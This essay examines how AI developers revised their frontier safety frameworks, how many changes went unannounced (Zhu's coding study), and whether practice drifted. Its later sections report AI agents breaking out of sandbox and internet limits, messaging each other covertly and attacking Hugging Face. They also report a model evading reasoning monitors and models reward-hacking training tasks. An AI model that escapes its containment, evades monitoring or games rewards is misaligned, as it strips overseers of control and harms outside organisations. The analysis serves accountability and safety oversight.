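Rasmussen saw risk management as a control problem. Governments and managers send laws, policies and plans down to the people doing hazardous work, and observations, incident reports and safety reviews come back up. A thermostat similarly needs a target temperature, a reading of the current one and a way to turn on the heating.

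In version 3 of Anthropic's policy, the Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out the targets, the Risk Reports give the measurements, and redlines show when the company has changed the rules themselves.

| Instrument | What outsiders can learn | Anthropic's control over it |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | Goals, target dates and whether the company met them | Sets the goals and grades itself |
| Risk Report | Estimates of risk, lapses in safeguards, thresholds crossed | Writes the report and redacts the public version |
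| Redline | Every change of wording | Decides whether to publish one |

One Roadmap goal was to get better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for them, and in February 2026 it gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method that could match all those outsiders combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of several months of paid searches.

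Anthropic keeps completed goals in a public archive with their original wording, so outsiders can check that it did not quietly make this goal easier. But they have to trust Anthropic about the result, because it chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself. Williams and Freund compare this to a student marking their own homework.

The Risk Reports have been more revealing. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had run contractor chats without its bioweapon filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this lapse lasted from the filters' introduction in May 2025 until April 2026.

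In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to. The lapse in its filters is a good example, since outsiders could hardly have discovered it. But the disclosure came late, and for eleven months anyone who read about the new safeguards would have had a false idea of how far they extended.

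Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also describes how the policy has changed, but only since the previous report, so it does not protect against a standard that moves from one report to the next.

### What outside reviewers could see

The nonprofit METR has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. In the first, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

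METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. METR also recommended leading indicators, which would show an acceleration in research sooner than a survey would. Anthropic used leading indicators in its August report, so the criticism seems to have improved its measurements, or at least to have matched what Anthropic already planned to do.

In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding two seemed "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how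 close Anthropic was to its own threshold, which readers of the private version could see.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking they had not.

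Anthropic had the right to redact these reviews. It redacted nothing in the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it could also have vetoed. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could be dangerous. The redactions also leave the public with the least evidence about the threshold that may matter most.

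An expert outside Anthropic could work out roughly where the company stood, though only after METR had spent months inside it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted material, concluded from public documents that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She published this conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) on 6 November, four days before Anthropic's declaration.

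### The limit on paper and the real one

The main objection to the hopeful reading is that outsiders can see the stated limit but not the danger boundary. When a council raises a speed limit from 50 to 70 km/h, every driver can see the new sign, but it doesn't show how fast a car can take the bend. Similarly, outsiders can follow every revision of a safety framework without learning how close a model is to causing serious harm.

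Rasmussen's advice works best where someone can find the real boundary. Naval engineers can calculate how much weight makes a ferry unstable and paint a line on the hull, but AI developers have nothing as reliable. Anthropic admitted in February that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". When it could not tell whether a model had passed one, it sensibly applied the stricter safeguards. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and an uncertain crossing persuaded hardly anyone.

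The research threshold has also been hard to define. "Double the rate" means two years of progress in one. Because progress compounds, models that would normally improve ninefold in a year must improve 81-fold to meet the threshold. In version 3.1, Anthropic compared the actual rate only with the rate it would expect without AI's help. In version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI was contributing much.

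Suppose the old record for progress was ninefold a year, and progress would now slow to fivefold without AI but is thirtyfold with its help.

| Version | Comparison | Improvement needed in a year | Met at thirtyfold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Expected rate without AI (5×) | 25× | Yes |
| 3.4 | Both that rate and the old record (9×) | 81× | No |

Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that progress may stay steady if AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. This reason is coherent, but very fast progress could be dangerous even at a steady rate, because safety work would have less time to keep up. Anthropic announced the change in July and declared the threshold met in November, so the new wording did not prevent a declaration, though it may have delayed one.

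The filings give more reason to doubt the hopeful reading. Anthropic told investors that it had failed to identify an earlier acceleration until after it had happened. A company can watch its stated limit closely and still get its position wrong, just as the people in Rasmussen's diagram can rely on a boundary they have misjudged.

### Thresholds that lost their numbers

Some revisions have made even the stated limit harder to see. Zhu found 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds, some of which removed numbers. Google DeepMind, for example, cut both the "2x" and the 2020–2024 base period from its research threshold, leaving only "historical rates".

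The missing dates matter as much as the missing number. Suppose AI progress ran at 1 unit a year from 2020 to 2024, then at 1.5 in 2025 and 2 in 2026. The 2026 rate is double that of the original period but only a third higher than that of 2025, which now also counts as historical. DeepMind could choose either comparison without breaking its rule, and if it always chose the most recent year, a steady acceleration might never look substantial. The old wording was not strict either, because "e.g." made the doubling only an example, but it gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

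xAI's old limit of one dishonest answer in two on the MASK test was more definite. A model that was dishonest 49% of the time would have passed, so the number can't have been anywhere near a reasonable standard of honesty. It was still useful, because anyone with access to the model and the test could check whether xAI had kept its rule. Nobody can do the same with the general standard of acceptable risk that replaced it.

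Although a company can therefore put a precise limit in the wrong place or set a vague one in good faith, a number makes it easier to notice when the company has crossed its limit or moved it. The hopeful reading depends mostly on people being able to notice this. Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety margin in 2024, but the research threshold in its current policy has a worked example, a limit on cost and a minimum of three generations of models for measuring past progress. Cotra could compare METR's findings with the threshold because it was so specific.

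### Whether criticism led to correction

Visible limits are useful as feedback only if someone acts on what they see. Critics did notice the relaxations. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The reviewers concluded that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts".

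The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, so the low grades are not surprising. The finding about pauses is easier to check, and the texts support it in Anthropic's case. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. More than half of them had answered it, he noted, but answering a survey is much easier than restoring a commitment.

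Anthropic's four revisions after version 3.0 are more likely to show a response to criticism, because they followed months of it. The clearest example is version 3.1, from April, which clarified two passages that Anthropic said readers had noted were unclear. One was the research threshold, which could have meant doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it meant the first, which is probably harder to reach, since twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

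In the other clarification, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. This addressed some of the alarm about the lost pause commitment but did not restore the commitment, since a company is always free to pause. Anthropic said the edit did not significantly change the policy.

Williams and Freund had also complained that only narrow conditions would trigger an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.2 partly addressed this by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request one, though Anthropic didn't say that Williams and Freund, or anyone else, had prompted the change.

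In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose the existence of every redaction in its public reports, which it was already doing. But it stopped promising to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show it to at least 200 employees. It openly cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information as its reasons. The policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, so this change weakens one means of correction.

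Criticism led to clearer wording, and perhaps to more outside review, but none of the four revisions restored a commitment that Anthropic had dropped in version 3.0. The general pause commitment, the promise to delete a model's weights if the company could not secure them, and the duty to write an affirmative case are still missing.

Anthropic has changed its practice more than its written policy. In the autumn it committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and it has begun working with them. Amodei now wants laws that would require such evaluators and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. He describes the company's recent measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until it formalizes them, Anthropic could end its pause on new releases without changing its written policy, unless one of the scenarios involving competitors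 applies.

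## How much of each revision is actually announced

The arguments so far assume that developers announced which commitments they relaxed. They did announce the best-known relaxations, but one revision of a safety framework can change dozens of commitments, and the developer chooses which changes to mention. Zhu found that developers' accounts of their revisions clearly mentioned just over a third of the material changes.

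### How the study works

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the matching passage in the newer one to see whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched the newer version for commitments with no counterpart in the older one, which brought the total to 710.

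A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what must follow from a test result. Rewording alone doesn't count as a change. One example of a trigger is fourfold growth in a model's effective compute, which used to prompt a full assessment at Anthropic.

For every material change, Zhu asked whether someone who had read only the revision account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. If so, the change is *announced*. An account can also announce a group of changes at once, provided readers could find the commitments and know which way they moved. A change is *partially announced* if the account names the commitment or its group but not the direction or substance. For example, Microsoft halved how often it reviews its framework and described this as "adjusting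 the update cadence". If the account doesn't point even to the right group, the change is *silent*.

Only a company's own publications count as accounts of its revisions. This excludes Karnofsky's blog post, which is the frankest explanation of Anthropic's version 3.0. xAI published no accounts, so its four revisions have no score. The remaining eight revisions contain 392 material changes in total.

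Zhu calculates two rates for each revision. If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number silent, then:

- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and didn't mention 27. If partially announced changes count as unannounced, the strict rate is 67% (58 of 86), which matters to a reader who wants to know what happened to a particular promise. The lenient rate counts only the changes Anthropic didn't mention. It is 31% (27 of 86), and is enough for someone who only needs to know where to look.

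### The results

| New version | Material changes | Announced | Partially | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
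| Microsoft 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Longer accounts were little more complete than short ones. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words. It explained at length why the company was loosening its unilateral commitments, but contained only three separate items. Google DeepMind clearly reported just over half of the changes in its version 3.1 with a six-item list of 358 words. Microsoft also published six items, in even fewer words, and had the worst score. Accounts with more items tended to leave out less, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

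Zhu gives redlined revisions an omission rate of zero because a redline shows every change. As a check, Zhu traced Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1 in full and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Readers who relied only on Anthropic's changelog and version history would have missed two of the five on the strict reading. The redline marked those two changes, but Anthropic never stated which way the commitments had moved.

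### What the accounts left out

The most important unannounced change came in version 2.0, where Anthropic softened its general pause commitment. The company did not identify this change in any of the eleven items in its account.

Version 2.0 kept a narrower promise to pause some training. Anthropic dropped that too in version 3.0, and Zhu coded both this change and the loss of the promise to delete model weights as announced. Zhu's evidence is the passage about "more realistic unilateral commitments", which mentions neither promise. Zhu's rules are sometimes generous to the developers, and a stricter coder might have called both changes partially announced.

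In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" so that outsiders could test its models more deeply. Version 2 leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and its twelve-item changelog omits this change. The changelog also omits a new footnote about models that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning or compressing another model. Under the footnote, such a model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the original was below the High threshold.

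In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped without announcement a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but did not yet have a clear threshold. It also moved its plans for independent security audits to a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which its announcement did not mention. The new wording is looser. The old text described periodic testing by well-known outside experts, while the new text describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

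These omissions only slightly weaken the argument that developers relaxed their commitments deliberately because of competition, since it depends mainly on relaxations the companies announced, such as OpenAI's competitor clause and Meta's new rule for high-risk models. They are a bigger problem for the hopeful view that the limit is still visible, which relies on outsiders noticing when a company moves it. Outsiders could have noticed most of these changes only by comparing the two texts themselves.

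### Whether companies report good news more readily

Zhu found that 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments, or three quarters, were weakenings. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one developer is left out. These figures exclude 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's revision. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up slightly less than half of all changes.

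Companies were also vaguer about the commitments they weakened. This table covers the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, and "weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed or moved.

| Change | Number | Silent, strict reading | Silent, lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 187 | 130 (70%) | 61 (33%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) | 16 (30%) |
| Added | 151 | 94 (62%) | 41 (27%) |

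On the strict reading, which requires an announcement to state the direction of a change, companies announced strengthenings more often than weakenings by 18 percentage points. On the lenient reading, which requires only the topic, the gap is three points and could easily be chance, so companies were about as likely to omit a strengthening entirely as a weakening. They named the topic but not the direction for 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. DeepMind's statement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels is one example.

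It is unclear how much the 18-point gap shows. Zhu's significance test gives a *p*-value of 0.022, meaning that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the changes were independent. But the changes in a revision aren't independent, because they all share one account, and Zhu discounts the same kind of test elsewhere in the study for this reason. The gap also depends heavily on version 3.1, in which DeepMind clearly reported eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings. Without that revision, the rates are 69% for strengthenings and 59% for weakenings, and the gap is about half as large.

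On the other hand, weakenings were harder to spot in seven of the eight revisions. If direction made no difference and each revision were like a coin toss, this would happen in seven or more revisions only about 4% of the time. Some of the margins are tiny, though. In Anthropic's version 3.0, the difference was two percentage points, and there were only four strengthenings to compare. The exception is Anthropic's version 2.0, where 45% of weakenings were silent on the strict reading, against 60% of strengthenings. Zhu's main example of a silent weakening, the softened pause commitment, comes from that revision.

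### Structural secrecy or decoupling

Zhu attributes the vague, group-level reporting to structural secrecy, an effect of dividing work that Vaughan found at NASA. The people who planned a revision also write its changelog, describing it theme by theme, as they understood it. They might write that they made the safeguard requirements less prescriptive without working out which individual promises this affected. This process would leave gaps in the changelog, but it would not obviously hide weakenings more than strengthenings.

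Zhu uses *decoupling*, a gap between the formal rules an organisation displays and what it does, to explain why weakenings are more likely to go unannounced. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling in 1977, and Nils Brunsson later wrote about "organised hypocrisy". If an organisation keeps formal rules partly for display, it will tend to describe what it adds and be quieter about what it loosens. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to mislead, since the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

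The first explanation is plausible but gives little indication of what insiders noticed. Someone at the company made every edit, and colleagues could read both versions in full, so insiders may have been well aware of a change that the public missed. Zhu accepts that silence is evidence only about what outsiders could see. For Vaughan's theory, it would matter more whether the directors who approved a revision had compared the full texts or read a summary like the public one.

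The case for decoupling is weaker. On the strict reading, 62% of additions were unannounced, a higher share than for strengthenings, although a company that wanted to show off its improvements would presumably start with its new commitments. Weakenings might also go unannounced for an innocent reason, since a removed commitment leaves nothing in the new text and someone summarising that text could easily forget it. Removals were unannounced 74% of the time, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was still 68% for commitments that the company had weakened but kept.

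A more basic problem is that Zhu compares the rules with the company's description of them, whereas decoupling is a gap between rules and practice. A company that drops a promise it was never going to keep closes that gap, even if it announces the change vaguely. Only evidence of what the company does can show whether its rules are for display.

The data support the more modest conclusion that companies tend to describe their relaxations in neutral or flattering words. This may be slight evidence against unnoticed drift, since a writer who chooses "adjusting" over "halving" probably knows which sounds better. But a writer who sincerely considers the change routine could choose the same word.

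### How reliable the figures are

A Claude model coded the 710 commitments. Zhu then checked 244 individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45. Three repeat runs of the model differed from at least one of Zhu's codes on 249 commitments. Zhu re-examined all 249, and new instances of the model coded them again without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50.

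Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disputes. The models come from Anthropic, whose two revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes in the main figures. A second human coder would make the codes more convincing, though none of this shows that they are biased. Zhu has published the materials a second coder would need.

The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment, but less on whether the company had announced it. On that question, the two other models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

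The re-examination also lowered one of the headline results, the lenient rate, from 53% to 30%, because Zhu moved dozens of changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The claim that accounts fail to identify most changes therefore looks fairly robust, but the share of changes with no mention at all depends heavily on how one reads vague sentences.

The rates also depend on the unit of counting. If Zhu counts whole sections of a framework, and treats a section as announced when the company announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has calculated comparable rates for other regulated standards, so it is hard to say whether AI developers are unusually bad at announcing their changes.

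### What the law requires of a revision

*California SB 53 (2025)* requires developers to publish and justify any "material modification" to their frameworks but doesn't define that term. Its framework rules apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using very large amounts of computing power. These companies must also review their frameworks at least once a year.

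The law also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company might break this rule by describing a serious weakening as an improvement, but it would probably be harder to prosecute if it only left the weakening out of its changelog.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires slightly more. The changelog must describe "how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and date. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office the full, unredacted text within five business days of approving it. Publicly, they have to release only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could therefore calculate Zhu's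 rates for every signatory, but the public might not have the texts to do so.

Readers need to know what a company changed in its framework as well as why. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its Frontier Compliance Framework, which according to Gallagher is the document it wrote to comply with the Californian law. It recorded that it had "revised risk tiers in Section 2.4 across all four systemic risk categories" to fit its evolving understanding of the threats. That gives the location and a reason, but readers can't tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser. They can't compare versions to find out, because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier ones from the site that hosts the document.

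Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. xAI and DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without a clear justification. xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August 2025 it wrote only that it "may notify" them. DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversee its framework, but it replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

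Stelling and colleagues accept that such changes may reflect learning, or may affect only what a company publishes and not what it does, but they object that outsiders can't tell. They contrast these revisions with Anthropic's version 3.0, which came with extensive public reasoning. Yet Zhu found that, on the strict reading, Anthropic left 58 of that version's 86 material changes unidentified. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic explained its main decision at length but never listed the other changes.

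Zhu proposes that the law should require companies to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would be enough. This would take little work, since Anthropic already publishes redlines for most revisions. Stating the direction could be harder, because 54 of the 230 weakenings in the study also strengthened the commitment in another respect, and a company would naturally emphasise the strengthening. Even so, critics could dispute a questionable label more easily than an omission they didn't know about.

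There is no sign yet that the California law has made accounts of revisions more complete. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after, but Zhu rightly draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions.

### Edits between versions

Without such a list, outsiders have to compare versions themselves. The Midas Project, the nonprofit Gallagher writes for, runs a tracker called Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' safety policies, including unannounced ones. Watchtower can alert people to a particular change, but it doesn't estimate what share of changes go unannounced.

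Companies can also alter a framework without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected spelling or a missing line in a table of contents. The exception was Meta, which replaced version 1.1 of its framework in March 2025, about two months after publishing it. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled the best. Meta also reworded the condition under which it would withhold a model. It published no account of these changes.

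## Whether practice moved without an announcement

Comparing two versions of a framework shows only what a company has promised. The company could cut its testing short without changing the text, or drop a promise and keep working as before. Rasmussen, Vaughan and Dekker wrote about what people did, so a case for drift at AI companies needs evidence of practice too.

### Four combinations of text and practice

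| | Practice holds | Practice slips |
|---|---|---|
| **Text unchanged** | The company does what it promised | The company departs from a promise that is still in print |
| **Text loosened** | The company has more room than it uses | Rule and behaviour loosen together |

Rasmussen mostly described people departing from rules that stayed the same. At Alaska Airlines, the maintenance schedule and the maintenance itself loosened together. NASA's case falls between the two, because its original design rule stayed in place while its working standard for O-ring damage loosened.

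These theories don't cover an organisation that loosens a rule but behaves as before, although the looser rule would allow its practice to weaken later. Practice can also become stricter while the written rule stays the same, as it did at OpenAI in August 2026.

If a company departs from a rule without changing the rule's text, there is no edit to record in a changelog, so someone has to notice the departure another way.

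### Early shortfalls

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported four shortfalls. One was the late round of evaluations that led it to lengthen the testing interval. It had also replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy. Some tests did not use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area of risk, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better compliance tracking.

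Three of these shortfalls led to changes in the rules, since Anthropic also clarified the passage about the autonomy tests and dropped the fixed margin. Practice changed first and the text followed within about a year, much as the accepted margin followed practice in the hospitals Cook and Rasmussen describe. But Anthropic found the shortfalls itself and published them. The late tests look like a single slip, and the new autonomy tests look like a considered decision. The missing techniques were probably an oversight, and Anthropic responded by tracking such gaps.

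xAI was less forthcoming. As Stelling and colleagues point out, it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers report a model's test results, despite having promised to share them. Grok 4 also exceeded capability thresholds for cyberattacks in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published the next month, no longer contained those thresholds. This order of events looks bad, but xAI published no account of the revision, so outsiders can't tell whether the model's results prompted it.

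The final version did set the limit of one dishonest answer in two on the MASK test. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The decision was evidently deliberate, and a week is too short for people to have got used to ignoring the rule.

### Disputed readings in 2026

The Midas Project noticed two more disputed releases in February 2026. In both cases the company left its framework unchanged and argued that it had complied.

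OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, High for cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own against its developers' intentions. On page 29 of its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might appear to fall short of the required standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, thought the wording was clear. Whichever reading was correct, OpenAI chose its interpretation deliberately and disclosed it where few people would read it.

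Google's case is less clear. On 12 February it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had committed to running new evaluations after any material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model covered the update, then added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, the public lacked the right documentation for seven days, but that wouldn't show that Google skipped the tests.

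Each dispute concerns a single release, so neither shows gradual drift. Drift would appear only if the company interpreted its rules more loosely with each release. Gallagher complains that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release.

### How OpenAI applied the "Critical" rating

OpenAI gave a much fuller account of how it handled Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had run tests over the previous few days and concluded from them the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI noticed the problem itself and announced it within a day, though it was already under scrutiny over the attack on Hugging Face.

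OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some of these controls. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored every task in which Astra used tools, and alerted staff who could stop the work. It also required new alignment tests and a period of restricted use before making Astra more widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

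The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the work that fell short and continued the rest. This would have satisfied the rule if OpenAI had already specified the safeguards, but it gave no date for doing so in its posts of 7 August and 1 September. Later in August, it was still setting higher safety standards for its largest training runs.

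OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. It published a summary of the safeguards but kept the full Safeguards Report internal, partly because the details could help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership used that report to judge the safeguards sufficient, so outsiders can't fully check that judgement.

One of the safeguards had also become less reliable. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI disclosed this near the top of the system card, along with evidence that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Six days after the release, it added a caution that a lack of observed failures did not prove the model was reliable in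 all settings.

OpenAI therefore made a considered decision under an unchanged framework, and its practice became stricter. If it had drifted into treating Critical models as normal, it probably would not have stopped work over the first one. Later models with the same rating will be a better test of drift, because the decision will no longer be new.

### Warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

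Some of OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. AI agents under test were supposed to work separately and, in many cases, without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions and began leaving each other messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe what people noticed and when:

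- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations.
- On 19 July, another alert led to the investigation that uncovered the attack.

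The first message was dated 12 May, so the unauthorised communication had gone on for 68 days when the investigation began. OpenAI still knew little on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

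According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was, although colleagues had seen both in May. This is the closest parallel in the record to structural secrecy at NASA. OpenAI has since admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

The on-call staff's decision to continue on 27 June also looks like the first stage of normalization, but a single decision could just as well be an error of judgement. The evidence for normalization would be stronger if staff had already dismissed a series of similar alerts, each time citing the previous one.

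The models themselves changed gradually. When OpenAI reviewed one training run after the attack, it found that agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to touch, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. It had not noticed the trend before then.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began checking on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during exercises meant to be simulations.

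Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. Neither company had noticed, nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. Infosecurity Magazine reported in September that Anthropic had since found a fourth case, which its first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search from 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no more.

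The misconfiguration was an error rather than gradual drift, but it went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the setup of the environment. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

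Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The first three incidents involved six test runs out of 141,006. If a company reviews a random fraction *s* of its runs, its chance of picking at least one of those six is 1 − (1 − *s*)^6. Reviewing 1% of runs gives a chance of about 6%, and reviewing 10% gives 47%. For a 95% chance, the company would need to review about 39%, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem. Anthropic's months without an alarm were therefore weak evidence that its tests were safe.

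### A slide that insiders caught

Anthropic's clearest case of gradual slippage involves its models' training tasks. A model can earn rewards by cheating on a flawed task, and may learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic used automated checks to flag suspect tasks and asked people to judge them.

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer. The company also discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because such training could teach them to hide what they are really doing. It traced the mistake to several misconfigurations, and found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

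Rasmussen's model fits this well, because the checks fell behind as production grew and nobody had to lower the standard. To see how much such flaws could matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. None of the company's public models that it tested in the same way behaved as badly.

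But Anthropic noticed the slide. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. In the same month, it began a wider security effort, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside companies.

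Anthropic published three revisions of its safety policy in April and May 2026, and its summaries mention none of this. On 31 August, after the test incidents, it told the public about the freeze. Someone following only the policy would have seen that Anthropic had just given up its general pause commitment, but missed both the slippage and an expensive effort to correct it.

### Safeguards that stayed in place

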